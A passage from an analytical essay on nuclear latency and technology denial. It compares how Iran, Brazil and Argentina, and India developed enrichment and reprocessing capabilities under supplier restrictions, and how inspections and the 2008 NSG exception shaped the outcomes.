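Iran's capability grew during both long periods of pressure and shrank or stood still when Iran had accepted limits in exchange for something. This pattern is hard to dismiss, especially for the period after 2018, because Iran had already complied for more than two years and changed course only after losing most of the promised relief. The pattern also fits Miller's advice that compliance should bring prompt relief.

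Pressure did have some effect. Oil and banking sanctions helped bring Iran into negotiations in 2013, and fear of invasion contributed to the halt of 2003. Eisenstadt mentions a common view that Tehran yields only to severe pressure, though he thinks the United States came to rely too heavily on sanctions and that Iran's "resistance economy" could weaken them. Iran may also have expanded enrichment to have more to trade. If so, some of the growth under pressure came from expecting a deal, and the two kinds of period are less independent than they appear in the table.

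The deal also limited Iran's equipment much more than its knowledge. Iran was allowed some testing of advanced centrifuges, and its engineers kept what they had learned. That helps to explain how Iran raised its uranium enrichment from 3.67 to 60 percent in less than two years. If the United States had not withdrawn so early, the deal might have shown whether regular trade and inspections would make Iran less interested in a bomb, or whether Iran would simply wait for the limits to expire.

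### Protection or provocation

Iranian leaders openly expected their nuclear capability to protect them. Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, a former president, said in 2005 that once Iran had mastered the fuel cycle, "to dare to attack Iran would be foolhardy". Fuhrmann quotes him and two Iranian diplomats who made similar remarks. One of the diplomats called enrichment a "virtual deterrent".

For some years events seemed to support Rafsanjani. In 2012 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu drew a public red line at 20 percent enrichment. Iran went far past it, but Israel did not openly attack the nuclear sites until June 2025, though it sabotaged plants and killed scientists. Levite and Dalton describe Israeli officials agonizing repeatedly. The officials worried partly that bombing would only delay Iran and might make it decide to build a weapon, which is the threat a latent deterrent relies on.

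Iran's missiles and air defenses also protected it during those years, as did Washington's reluctance to join a war and the large rocket arsenal that Iran's ally Hezbollah held on Israel's border. By early 2025 Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah and damaged Iran's air defenses. The attack came soon afterward, when Iran was closer to a bomb than ever. If being close to a bomb had been the main deterrent, Iran should have been safer in 2025 than in 2012.

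The argument that Iran's threshold status invited the attack rests partly on the attack's targets, which included the enrichment plants, and partly on its timing. Levite and Dalton think Israel struck after apparently concluding that Iran was moving beyond the threshold. But American intelligence officials testified in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorized the program he had suspended in 2003. Israel had also been less alarmed in the past. *The Nature of Nuclear Hedging* cites a 2012 interview in which the head of Israel's armed forces told the newspaper Haaretz that he did not believe Iran would decide to develop nuclear weapons.

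Fuhrmann can reasonably claim that the attack fits his theory, since he had already judged that Iran lacked a reputation for restraint. But such a reputation depends on what an enemy believes, and if every attacked state counts as having failed to reassure its enemies, no attack could disprove the theory. He had also thought that Iran might convince attackers its program could survive a first strike, since it could hide and disperse centrifuges and uranium. Israel and the United States attacked anyway, although much of the uranium may have survived.

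The war of 2026 complicates both sides of the debate. By February the known enrichment plants were in ruins, so Iran was probably further from a bomb than it had been before June 2025. Losing much of its capability did not keep it safe. It was attacked again, and Trump has said the purpose was to prevent a weapon. Iran's enemies could no longer see what remained, and this uncertainty seems to have worried them without deterring them. The Business Times notes that both campaigns followed IAEA findings. Iran says the attackers used the inspectors' legal authority as cover, and it now refuses regular monitoring while it is under threat. Inspections are one of the few ways a threshold state can reassure its enemies, but Iran now has reason to think inspections also help them.

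Leaders in Tehran might conclude that their mistake was to stop short of building a bomb. As Levite and Dalton point out, they can compare what happened to Iran, Iraq, Libya and Ukraine with the experience of North Korea, which has nuclear weapons and which nobody has bombed. That comparison is incomplete, because North Korea could devastate Seoul with conventional artillery long before it had a warhead, and an Iranian rush to build a bomb in 2015 or 2020 might well have brought the attack sooner.

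Eisenstadt warned in 2023 that the younger hardliners the supreme leader was promoting might not share his commitment to hedging. That leader is now dead, but according to Levite and Dalton, Iranian officials still claim to want to keep their nuclear gains and go no further.

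## Brazil and Argentina: secret enrichment and mutual inspection

Like Iran, Brazil and Argentina enriched uranium in secret after suppliers refused to help them, but nobody bombed their plants. By the early 1990s the two countries had agreed to inspect each other, and both kept the right to enrich. They also had more legal freedom than Iran because, when they started, neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which both considered discriminatory. International safeguards covered only what foreign suppliers had sold them on condition that it be safeguarded, so either country could build its own plant in secret without breaking the treaty.

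### Brazil's German deal and the program beside it

Brazil bought its first power reactor, Angra 1, from the American company Westinghouse. It wanted two more and the technology to build them, but the United States would not transfer the technology. In 1974 Washington added that future fuel sales would depend on availability. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler 2015) records retired officials from Brazil and Argentina discussing declassified documents with historians. In it, the Brazilian diplomat Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves recalls that these restrictions led Brazil to approach France and then West Germany.

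The agreement that Brazil and West Germany signed in June 1975 covered eight reactors and the technology to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. Brazil hoped for centrifuges, but West Germany shared that technology with Britain and the Netherlands through URENCO, and they would not release it. West Germany offered the jet nozzle process instead. In this process, a mixture of uranium gas and a much lighter gas shoots around a tight curve, the heavier uranium molecules drift towards the outside, and a blade splits the stream in two. Each pass separates very little, so a plant needs many stages and a great deal of electricity. Nobody had run the process on a commercial scale, and Brazil eventually dropped it.

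The deal also had unusually strict safeguards that covered information as well as equipment. If Brazil had built its own plant by copying the German technology, inspectors could have demanded access to it. President Carter then persuaded West Germany to withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor, 2015) dates this to 1977, while Mallea and colleagues date it to 1978. Fifty years after the agreement, only one of the eight reactors was running.

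From 1979 Brazil ran a second program outside international safeguards. The army, navy and air force each had their own laboratories, staff and budgets, and the main funding came from trading uranium concentrate to Iraq for oil. The navy worked on centrifuges with a civilian research institute in São Paulo. Castro Neves says that the first machines ran at the end of 1981 and that one exploded at its critical speed. After that, he says, the engineers surrounded the test chambers with sandbags and stood outside. By late 1983 they had eight centrifuges. Mallea and colleagues report that Brazil acquired parts and blueprints in Europe, though Castro Neves remembers the machines as entirely Brazilian.

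### Argentina's hidden plant

Argentina's power reactors ran on natural uranium, so they needed no enrichment. But its research reactor used uranium enriched to 90 percent, and in 1977 Argentina agreed to build another for Peru that needed 20 percent. The United States was supposed to supply the fuel, but the Carter administration suspended deliveries. In March 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which required countries to accept inspection of all their nuclear activities before importing American nuclear technology.

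That year Argentina's military government authorized an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. It used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly more easily. Roberto Ornstein, who handled international relations at Argentina's atomic energy commission, did not know about the plant at first, even though the commission's president, Carlos Castro Madero, was a childhood friend. The planners feared that American pressure would stop them before they had enriched anything. When satellite photographs made Washington suspicious, the planners camouflaged the site and gave the American embassy's nuclear attaché a sham tour.

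Argentina announced its success on 18 November 1983, shortly before an elected president, Raúl Alfonsín, took office. Ornstein says Alfonsín chose to let the outgoing junta make the announcement. Argentina's military president wrote to his Brazilian counterpart, João Figueiredo, before telling the rest of the world.

### Denial, ambition and rivalry

Denial explains the start of Argentina's enrichment better than it explains Iran's. Ornstein calls Pilcaniyeu a consequence of Carter's policy, and the dates fit. But he worked for the commission that built it, and Mallea and colleagues warn that former officials tend to reconstruct the past to suit themselves. More importantly, the Soviet Union sold Argentina enriched uranium under safeguards in the early 1980s, and Argentina finished Pilcaniyeu anyway. A government that worried only about fuel could have stopped building it. Ornstein himself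 says that Castro Madero wanted to master as many nuclear technologies as he could, and in 1978 Argentina also announced a reprocessing plant at Ezeiza, near Buenos Aires.

Brazil's national nuclear energy commission, CNEN, was already arguing that the German deal would never give the country command of the whole fuel cycle, while Nuclebrás, the state company in charge of the deal, defended it. CNEN's case for working alone grew stronger as more suppliers backed out. Spektor attributes the division of the secret program among the three armed services to their competition for scarce money, not to a grand strategy.

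The armed forces' autonomy also explains the most alarming part of the Brazilian program. In August 1986 the newspaper Folha de São Paulo revealed that the air force had drilled shafts at Cachimbo, in the Amazon region, apparently for nuclear tests. Brazil told Argentina that they were for nuclear waste. A shortage of reactor fuel would not explain test shafts. In 1990 the science minister, José Goldemberg, said that the armed forces had given the president a fifty-page plan for a weapons program. Spektor nevertheless finds that the officers who wanted a bomb never prevailed. Most of the contested funding went to the navy, which wanted submarine reactors and argued against weapons.

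Scholars disagree about how much the two neighbors feared each other. João Resende-Santos and Charles Kupchan, whose work Spektor reviews, think each country built up its capability as insurance against the other. Both armies had contingency plans for a war, and in October 1985 Argentina reported that a Brazilian military aircraft had twice left its course to fly over Pilcaniyeu. But the archives and interviews give little support to the idea of an arms race. After the 1983 announcement, a Brazilian diplomat in Buenos Aires studied the electricity supply around Pilcaniyeu and concluded that it could not power enough compressors for significant enrichment. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) describes a political rivalry that never became nuclear.

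This evidence fits a rivalry over prestige better than one driven by fear. Dunlap (2021), in *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina's and Brazil's Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980*, finds that nuclear officials were already making progress towards technical cooperation while their governments competed. Brazil sped up its work after Pilcaniyeu, but a country can want to match a neighbor's achievement without feeling threatened by it. Rubens Ricupero, a Brazilian presidential adviser, said that when Brazil announced its enrichment in 1987 it was "as if we had tied the game", which made it easier to persuade the nuclear establishment to accept limits.

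### From secret plants to shared inspections

Brazil and Argentina took the first step toward nuclear cooperation in October 1979, when they settled a dispute over Itaipu, a dam that Brazil and Paraguay were building upstream of Argentina. They had quarreled over it since the late 1960s. In May 1980, Figueiredo became the first Brazilian president to visit Argentina since 1935 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement. Argentina lent Brazil uranium, and a Brazilian company made the lower part of the pressure vessel for Argentina's Atucha II reactor. A plan for Argentina to supply fuel tubes failed because nobody had consulted the company that ran Brazil's reactor.

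Cooperation began while generals still governed both countries. Being denied foreign technology even encouraged it. Castro Madero expected American pressure to grow, and he thought working openly with Brazil would help convince foreigners that neither country had a weapons program. The American congressman Paul Findley had suggested in 1977 that the two countries inspect each other. Argentina was interested, but Brazil's foreign ministry rejected the idea.

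Alfonsín revived the idea of mutual inspection in 1985. Brazil's new civilian president, José Sarney, would not accept it but agreed that November to a joint working group. In July 1987 Alfonsín showed Sarney around Pilcaniyeu. Two months later Sarney sent Ricupero to tell Alfonsín about Brazil's enrichment before the public heard of it, and in April 1988 Alfonsín visited the navy's centrifuge plant at Iperó. Sarney toured Ezeiza that November. The visits established that civilian leaders could open these sites despite resistance from some of their own officials. The head of CNEN, for example, had advised Sarney against inviting Alfonsín, fearing that demands for openness would keep growing. But neither president could tell from a tour how much uranium a plant had produced.

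Their successors, Fernando Collor of Brazil and Carlos Menem of Argentina, turned these gestures into obligations. Brazil's constitution had limited nuclear activity to peaceful purposes since 1988, and in September 1990 Collor held a public ceremony to seal the test shaft at Cachimbo. In November he and Menem agreed on a common system of accounting for nuclear material. In July 1991 the two countries signed an agreement in Guadalajara, Mexico, that set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run the system and banned all nuclear explosions, including those they had once defended as peaceful. Menem's government also gave up the Condor II missile.

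Brazil, Argentina, ABACC and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then signed a four-party safeguards agreement on 13 December 1991, which took effect on 4 March 1994, according to the IAEA. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. None of these agreements required either country to give up enrichment. Brazil later opened a commercial centrifuge plant at Resende, while Argentina's plant at Pilcaniyeu stayed small and was idle for long periods.

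### How ABACC inspects

ABACC has a small permanent staff in Rio de Janeiro and borrows most of its inspectors from the two countries' nuclear organizations. Inspectors from each country inspect sites in the other. Each government first sends ABACC the design of every plant and a list of its nuclear material, and then reports changes. Inspectors compare these reports with the plant's own records, count and weigh containers, take samples, and check seals and cameras.

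The basic test at an enrichment plant is whether as much uranium-235 comes out as went in. Suppose an operator feeds in ten tonnes of natural uranium, which contains about 71 kilograms of uranium-235. The operator declares one tonne of product enriched to 4 percent, which contains 40 kilograms, so the nine tonnes of leftover uranium should contain about 31. If samples indicate only 28, either the measurements are wrong or three kilograms have gone somewhere else. Inspectors also have to check the enrichment level, since a plant could use undeclared uranium to make undeclared product and the declared accounts would still balance.

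The IAEA usually inspects alongside ABACC but draws its own conclusions. In December 2025 ABACC held joint training for six of its inspectors and six from the IAEA on the procedures for Brazil's enrichment plants, partly at Resende. The IAEA's role matters because Brazil and Argentina might not always be strict with each other. Both have enrichment secrets to protect and have long resented outside pressure. But an Argentine engineer who has worked on enrichment may notice things that a generalist would miss, and Argentina has more reason than most countries to care what Brazil is doing.

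Accounting works best at plants that inspectors know about. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access, would help them look for undeclared plants, but neither country has signed it. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group gave the two countries, which had once been denied technology, a partial exception to its rules by accepting the regional system as a temporary substitute for the protocol when members consider selling enrichment or reprocessing technology.

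### Centrifuges behind screens, and fuel at sea

In 2004 Brazil put screens around the centrifuges at Resende and refused to let IAEA inspectors see them. It said it was protecting a valuable design. Others suspected that the machines resembled URENCO's and that Brazil wanted to hide where it had got them. Under a compromise reached that year, the centrifuges stayed covered, but inspectors could examine the pipes and valves around them and take samples. This access is more useful than a view of the rotors for detecting weapon-grade production, because to make weapon-grade uranium an operator would normally have to change the piping or run the uranium through again. It is less useful for estimating how much the machines could produce if Brazil ever expelled the inspectors.

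The navy's submarine raises a harder problem because inspectors can't easily measure fuel inside a vessel on patrol, and a navy will not want them to study the reactor. Article 13 of the four-party agreement allows special procedures in place of normal safeguards while a country uses nuclear material to propel a submarine or run a prototype reactor on land. According to the IAEA (2024), Brazil told the agency in December 2021 that it wanted to negotiate such an arrangement. Brazil (2022) says it submitted its first proposal the following May. A March 2026 version of the online encyclopedia article *Brazilian Navy Nuclear Program* still described the issue as unresolved and the land prototype as under construction.

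A central question is when the special procedures should start. Inspectors can follow the uranium through enrichment and fuel manufacture if the procedures apply only once the fuel is sealed in the reactor. An earlier start would keep more material out of the normal accounts for longer, making it easier to divert some. Brazil's answer will also matter elsewhere. Da Silva notes in *Safeguards and nuclear-powered submarines* that Australia plans to operate such submarines and that South Korea and Iran have shown interest. Because Brazil would make its own fuel, its arrangement could be a particularly useful precedent for a state that wants both a submarine and an enrichment plant.

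### What the refusals changed

The two countries provide the best support so far for the claim that denial makes a state try harder. Narang counts both as technical hedgers, with no acute threat, yet each responded to refusal by building a secret enrichment program. Prestige and a wish for autonomy also drove them. They had less to lose than South Korea, which needed American troops. The United States could withhold fuel and technology from Argentina, but it had no comparable security relationship to threaten.

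Denial probably also left Argentina more capable. Its power stations did not need enriched uranium, and if the Americans had kept supplying its research reactors, it might never have built an enrichment plant. But the plant was small and short of electricity. Brazil had wanted enrichment all along, so whether denial left it more capable depends on the date. With German centrifuges, it could have had an inspected commercial plant by the 1980s or 1990s. Its own enrichment plant at Resende opened in 2006, thirty-one years after the German deal. In 1990 Brazil was probably less capable than it would have been with access, but today it has its own centrifuge design and needs no supplier's permission to build more. A plant bought from Germany might have left it more dependent.

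Neither country's latency led to war or a bomb, which counts against the claim that such latency is dangerous. But circumstances explain much of this outcome. Officials from both countries who met at Los Alamos in 1998 said that cooperation was possible because their security concerns about each other were "never overriding". Both governments were short of money, and their programs had reached similar levels. Alfonsín and Sarney, both civilians who had followed military rulers, also had reason to open the plants because it helped them assert authority over the armed forces. Few of these conditions hold between Iran and Israel or between North and South Korea.

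Even in South America, the outcome was less secure than it looks now. After Britain, a nuclear-armed state, defeated Argentina in the Falklands in 1982, some Argentine officers discussed whether nuclear weapons could help win the islands. They had little power to pursue the idea because the defeat had discredited the junta. Mallea and colleagues asked how Brazil would have reacted if Argentina had gone ahead, and found no clear answer.

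## India: the fuel cycle from the 1974 cut-off to the 2008 exception

India, like Brazil and Argentina at the time, stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but unlike them it exploded a nuclear device, in May 1974. Suppliers then refused it most nuclear trade until 2008, when they made an exception that no other state outside the treaty has received. People who think denial creates self-reliance often cite the reactors, fuel plants and eventually weapons that India built in those 34 years, but much of what it built grew out of help it had received before the test.

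### Foreign help before the test

The physicist Homi Bhabha, who founded India's nuclear program, drew up a three-stage plan in the 1950s to use the country's thorium. India has a great deal of thorium but only modest reserves of uranium, and thorium can't start a chain reaction by itself. In the first stage, reactors burn uranium and produce plutonium as a by-product, as the current head of India's Atomic Energy Commission explains in ETV Bharat's *Rs 7.5 Lakh-Cr Pvt Investment Likely In Nuke Sector* (2026). In the second, fast breeder reactors run on that plutonium and make more fuel than they consume. The third stage would use fuel bred from thorium. Each later stage depends on reprocessing spent fuel from the one before, so India wanted reprocessing, one of the two most sensitive steps in the fuel cycle, twenty years before its suppliers cut it off.

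India chose pressurized heavy-water reactors for the first stage. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural, unenriched uranium. This suited India, which didn't want to depend on other countries for fuel, but each reactor needs a large stock of heavy water, which is hard to make.

Foreigners helped with nearly all of the early work. France signed a reactor agreement with India in 1951, according to *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*. Canada offered a research reactor, CIRUS, in 1955 and paid $9.5 million of the cost, about $17 million, as aid, according to *Exporting Disaster*, a critical history of Canadian reactor sales. The United States supplied the heavy water, and CIRUS started in 1960. The Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Milestones* lists a German-built heavy-water plant in 1962 and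 an American agreement in 1963 to supply enriched fuel for a power station at Tarapur, north of Bombay. In 1964 a plant at Trombay began extracting plutonium from CIRUS fuel. Indian engineers built that plant, but they used a process the United States had published and hired an American firm to help with the design.

The Canadian agreement included minimal safeguards, according to the National Security Archive, and India insisted on the freedom to use nuclear technology "for any peaceful purposes", including explosions. The Nuclear Museum notes that CIRUS, the reactor Canada supplied, produced most of the plutonium for the 1974 test. India therefore reached its first explosion largely through access to foreign technology. If Canada had refused to supply the reactor in 1955, or had insisted on strict inspection, India would probably have needed several more years.

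### What suppliers stopped selling

Canada cut off almost all nuclear help four days after the test. The Nuclear Weapon Archive reports that this halted work on a second power reactor in Rajasthan and a heavy-water plant at Kota. Washington reacted more mildly at first, and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger declined to criticize India.

The American dispute with India came later and was mostly about Tarapur, where General Electric had built two reactors that needed enriched fuel. India would not accept the full inspections required by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. President Carter nevertheless approved two more shipments in 1980, and the Senate let them go ahead by two votes. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead, and China and Russia later took over. This kept the reactors running under the same safeguards as before, without a change in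 American law.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group published its first guidelines in 1978, but these required safeguards only on the goods its members sold. The members did not agree until 1992 to refuse reactors and fuel to any non-weapon state that kept some of its nuclear sites closed to inspectors. The Soviet Union was therefore able to agree in 1988 to build two large reactors at Kudankulam, on India's southern tip, and Russia later built them under that deal. India's exclusion was gradual and had gaps, which makes it harder to say what a complete refusal would have done.

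### What India built, and how long it took

Indian engineers had to finish projects that Canada and France had helped to start, and then build reactors without foreign partners. The table gives the year construction began and the year commercial operation began or, for the two breeders, the year of the first sustained chain reaction.

| Reactor | Foreign part in it | Begun | Running | Years |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
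| Rajasthan-1 | Canada built it | 1965 | 1973 | 8 |
| Rajasthan-2 | Canada left in 1974 | 1968 | 1981 | 13 |
| Madras-1 | Canadian design, Indian builders | 1971 | 1984 | 13 |
| Fast Breeder Test Reactor | French design, French help ended after 1974 | 1972 | 1985 | 13 |
| Kakrapar-1 | Standard Indian design | 1984 | 1993 | 9 |
| Tarapur-4 | Indian design | 2000 | 2005 | 5 |
| Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor | Indian design | 2004 | 2026 | 22 |
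| Kakrapar-3 | Indian design | 2010 | 2023 | 13 |
| Rajasthan-7 | Indian design | 2011 | 2025 | 14 |

The power reactors under construction in 1974 took about five years longer than Rajasthan-1. Canada's withdrawal was not the only cause, because Indian firms were also making many large components for the first time. By the early 2000s India could build a heavy-water reactor in about five years. Construction slowed again after suppliers had relented, so denial doesn't explain the later delay. Rajasthan-8, begun in 2011, received permission for its first chain reaction on 19 November 2026, according to Indian Defense News' *AERB Clears Key Milestone For Rajasthan's Indigenous 700 MW Nuclear Reactor* (2026). India was scaling up to a larger design, which probably explains part of the delay.

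India also learned to repair its existing reactors. Frontline's *Thwarted nuclear ambitions* (2000) reports that cracks in Rajasthan-1, the reactor Canada built, forced the operator to limit it to 100 megawatts, about half its original capacity. Indian engineers later used their own methods to replace all the coolant channels in Rajasthan-2.

Heavy water was the most serious bottleneck. A plant at Baroda opened in 1977, but the one at Kota, which Canada had abandoned, did not open until the mid-1980s. In the meantime, India bought heavy water for the Rajasthan reactors from the Soviet Union, which insisted on safeguards. The Madras reactors used heavy water that came without such conditions, so inspectors had no right to enter. Suppliers could therefore obtain inspections only where India still depended on them. By 2008, India had stockpiled more than enough heavy water for its planned reactors.

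Reprocessing suffered less, because India had mastered it before the cut-off. India opened a second plant at Tarapur in the 1970s and a third at Kalpakkam, near Madras, in the 1990s. Denial of foreign supplies set back the test breeder but also led India to develop new expertise. France would not supply the highly enriched uranium the design required, so Indian chemists developed a plutonium-rich carbide fuel that no other country had used to run an entire reactor. The reactor started nine years late with a small core and did not reach its design power until 2022.

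India still relied partly on foreign technology in these years. The CIA's *India's Nuclear Procurement Strategy* (1982) describes a "growing crisis" in the civil program and Indian purchases of sensitive technology on grey markets to get around export controls. The cut-off also did little to obstruct the weapons program, which needed far less material than the power stations did. In 1985 India started Dhruva, a larger research reactor than CIRUS, at Trombay outside safeguards, and in 1998 India tested nuclear weapons.

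### Missed targets and idle reactors

India missed its nuclear power targets by a wide margin. A 1970 plan called for 2,700 megawatts by 1980, but the country had about 640 that year. In 1984 the Department of Atomic Energy set a target of 10,000 megawatts by 2000. Frontline reports that the department cut this to 5,700 in 1990 and 3,720 in 1994. At the start of 2000 India had 2,280 megawatts, less than a quarter of the 1984 target.

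Frontline mainly blames a shortage of money. Between the mid-1980s and 1998, the planned reactors required about 150 billion rupees, but the government provided only about 26 billion, or 17 percent. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl also led to longer safety reviews. The denial of foreign technology may have worsened the shortage of money, since foreign suppliers often provide credit (a Russian loan was to cover 80 percent of the cost of Kudankulam). But the government provided so little of the required money that it suggests it was not determined to respond to foreign refusals with greater effort.

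South Korea offers a rough comparison. It could buy foreign reactors and fuel, although the United States denied it reprocessing. Its first power reactor opened nine years after Tarapur, but by the end of 2000 it had about 13,700 megawatts of nuclear capacity. It also had faster economic growth and better-funded utilities than India, so access to foreign reactors and fuel explains only part of the difference.

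In the 2000s India lacked enough fuel to run its reactors at full capacity. *Performance Audit on Management of fuel for Pressurised Heavy Water Reactors* (2008), by India's Comptroller and Auditor General, found that the heavy-water reactors ran at 80 percent of capacity in 2002–03 but only 50 percent in 2007–08. Capacity grew by about half between 2002 and March 2007, yet output in 2007–08 was 14 percent lower than in 2002–03. The auditor put the lost electricity at 21.8 billion kilowatt-hours, worth about 60 billion rupees.

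The auditor blamed the fuel shortage on poor planning. India had identified enough uranium, but opening a mine takes ten to fifteen years, and the department had not matched its mines to its reactors' needs. The country's only uranium mill was too small for the mines already open, and in March 2007 93,472 tonnes of ore were waiting to be processed. A committee had warned in August 2000 that fuel might run short from 2003–04, but the department still sought approval for four more reactors without telling the cabinet specifically that they would lack fuel. The department replied that it had built them deliberately, so that engineers and manufacturers would not lose their skills.

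Frontline's *Fuel crisis* (2009) adds that the government had underfunded the mines in the 1990s, though the department had no such excuse after 2000. The shortage therefore resulted from both bad planning, which left India short of its own fuel, and denial, which limited its ability to buy fuel abroad. The auditor's figures suggest that access to foreign uranium mattered more in the longer term. Running 10,000 megawatts of heavy-water reactors for forty years would take about 101,600 tonnes of uranium resources, but only 71,159 tonnes of India's resources were economically viable.

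### The exception of 2008

In July 2005 President George W. Bush, who wanted India as a partner in Asia, agreed with Prime Minister Manmohan Singh to reopen nuclear trade. India would first separate its civil nuclear sites from its military ones. In March 2006 it announced a plan to put 14 of its 22 power reactors, including those still being built, under permanent safeguards by 2014.

| | Power reactors |
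|---|---|
| Already due for safeguards under earlier foreign deals | Tarapur 1–2, Rajasthan 1–2, Kudankulam 1–2 |
| Newly opened to inspectors | Rajasthan 3–6, Kakrapar 1–2, Narora 1–2 |
| Kept outside | Tarapur 3–4, Madras 1–2, Kaiga 1–4 |

Inspectors thus gained access to eight reactors. Another eight, with a combined capacity of 2,400 megawatts, remained closed to them, as did both breeders, Dhruva, the enrichment plant and most of the reprocessing work. India agreed to shut down CIRUS in 2010 but kept the right to decide whether each future reactor would be civil or military.

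The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, approved the exception on 6 September 2008. Its *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) lets members sell nuclear goods to India's safeguarded civil program even though other Indian sites remain closed to inspectors. In return, according to the statement, India promised to follow the group's export guidelines, continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear testing, and work toward a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear weapons. The text does not directly address what would happen if India tested again, as Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) points out, but each government can still stop its own sales.

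The exception did less to open up trade in enrichment and reprocessing technology. In June 2010 India asked the United States to ensure that it could buy both without restrictions, according to an NTI chronology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2011 rules reserved such sales for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a condition that still excludes India. The restriction has little practical effect because India already has both technologies.

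### Fuel arrived, but few foreign reactors

Imported uranium helped quickly. BOOM reports that Canada signed a cooperation agreement with India in 2010 and later contracted to supply 3,220 tonnes over five years for $350 million. At the rate of fuel use Frontline gives, that would fuel roughly 3,700 megawatts of heavy-water reactors for the five years, slightly more than India had in 2007. Kazakhstan, Russia and France also sold uranium to India.

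Nuclear output rose 67 percent, from 109.6 billion kilowatt-hours in 2007–12 to 183.5 billion in 2012–17, according to figures a minister gave parliament, reported in Electricity Forum's *Indian government takes steps to get nuclear back on track*. New reactors contributed to the increase, as did fuel. Output was 33 percent below target in the first period and 24 percent below in the second. The minister blamed the shortfalls on the fuel shortage before 2009–10, protests and court cases at Kudankulam, and late construction.

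India may use imported fuel only in reactors under safeguards, but the imports let it save its own uranium for weapons or for the eight reactors outside safeguards. Critics of the exception objected to this from the start. The imports don't prove that India has made more bombs as a result, but without them it might have had to choose between producing electricity and producing weapon material.

India has had much less success with foreign reactors. French and American companies discussed very large projects after 2008, but by late 2026 none of the reactors they proposed was under construction. The largest project, a 9,900-megawatt plant at Jaitapur on the west coast, has been stalled for years, partly because its electricity would be expensive, according to The Indian Express' *SHANTI Act push*. Only Russia is building reactors that it agreed to supply after the exception. The Hindi news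 outlet Aaj Tak (2026) gives completion dates from June 2027 to March 2030 for Russia's four additional 1,000-megawatt units at Kudankulam.

Indian law also discouraged sellers. A 2010 act gave plant operators wide rights to claim against equipment suppliers after an accident, and a 1962 act kept nuclear power in state hands, as World Nuclear News' *India's Lok Sabha passes SHANTI atomic energy bill* explains. Parliament replaced both in December 2025 with the SHANTI Act, which lets private companies own and run nuclear plants. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* says the act took effect on 21 December, but CMS INDUSLAW's *SHANTI Act 2025* says the old restrictions apply until the government brings the act into force. The government published draft rules for consultation in August 2026 and was still finalizing them in September.

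India now aims to have 100,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2047. It has about 9,000 in 24 reactors, and another 17 reactors totaling about 13,000 megawatts are at various stages of development, according to ETV Bharat. To reach the goal, India would have to add more than 4,000 megawatts a year, compared with an average of about 250 since 2000.

The prototype breeder is outside safeguards, so the exception did not open it to foreign suppliers. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor reaches criticality* (2026) reports that the reactor achieved its first sustained chain reaction in April 2026, rather than in 2010 as planned. Its cost had more than doubled, to 81.8 billion rupees. The plant that will reprocess its fuel was due in 2014 and should now open in December 2029. Breeders elsewhere have had similar trouble. Japan built its Monju reactor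 with full access to foreign technology, but the reactor started in 1994 and ran for less than a year in total before closing for good. So better access might not have saved India much time.

### Self-reliance or delay

*India's Atomic Energy Programme*, published by the IAEA, says India "consciously avoided softer options" and eventually gained a complete fuel cycle, which it calls unique among developing countries. On that account India chose self-reliance, and Bhabha's plan confirms that it did so well before 1974. The cut-off therefore can't have caused this ambition, but it did remove the easier alternatives, and India learned to make heavy water, carbide fuel and entire reactors that it might otherwise have imported for much longer.

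The competing view is that India was already on this path and denial slowed it down. The stalled projects of the 1970s and the fuel shortage support this, although underfunding and poor planning account for much of the shortfall in electricity. The two views conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different outcomes. By 2008 India probably had less nuclear generating capacity than it would have had with access to foreign technology and fuel, but a greater ability to build and fuel its own reactors.

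Foreign suppliers have been willing to sell to India since 2008, but the industry it developed under denial has kept building heavy-water reactors of Indian design. Industry executives quoted by The Indian Express expect these to dominate the next phase too. This suggests that the effect of denial has lasted, but foreign reactors also cost too much for many Indian buyers, so even a country that had never been refused might now make the same choice.

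Denial also gave suppliers leverage, which supporters of the self-reliance view tend to leave out. India's reactors were half idle for lack of uranium, and its need for fuel probably helped persuade it to open eight reactors to inspectors. If India had acted on the auditor's complaints ten years earlier, it would have had less reason to agree.

### Whether suppliers rewarded India for holding out

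The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the exception a "nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". Treaty members had given up nuclear weapons partly in return for civil technology, and India was getting the technology while keeping its weapons. The peace organization WILPF said that the exception broke the treaty's rules and that the United States had forced it on six reluctant governments.

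The comparison with South Korea supports the objection. In 2010 the United States agreed on terms that would let India reprocess American-origin fuel at a new, safeguarded plant. South Korea, which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and gave up its weapons program, is still asking for similar consent.

Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, welcomed the end of a "technology denial regime", which had also covered supercomputers and rocket engines, and attributed the change to India's "impeccable non-proliferation credentials". India had not run an export network like Khan's, and it had not broken a non-proliferation treaty because it had never signed one. Canada might dispute "impeccable", since it had supplied the CIRUS reactor only for peaceful use. A more practical argument for the exception is that India had already tested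 weapons and would not give them up, so further denial could only keep its civil reactors short of fuel and closed to inspectors.

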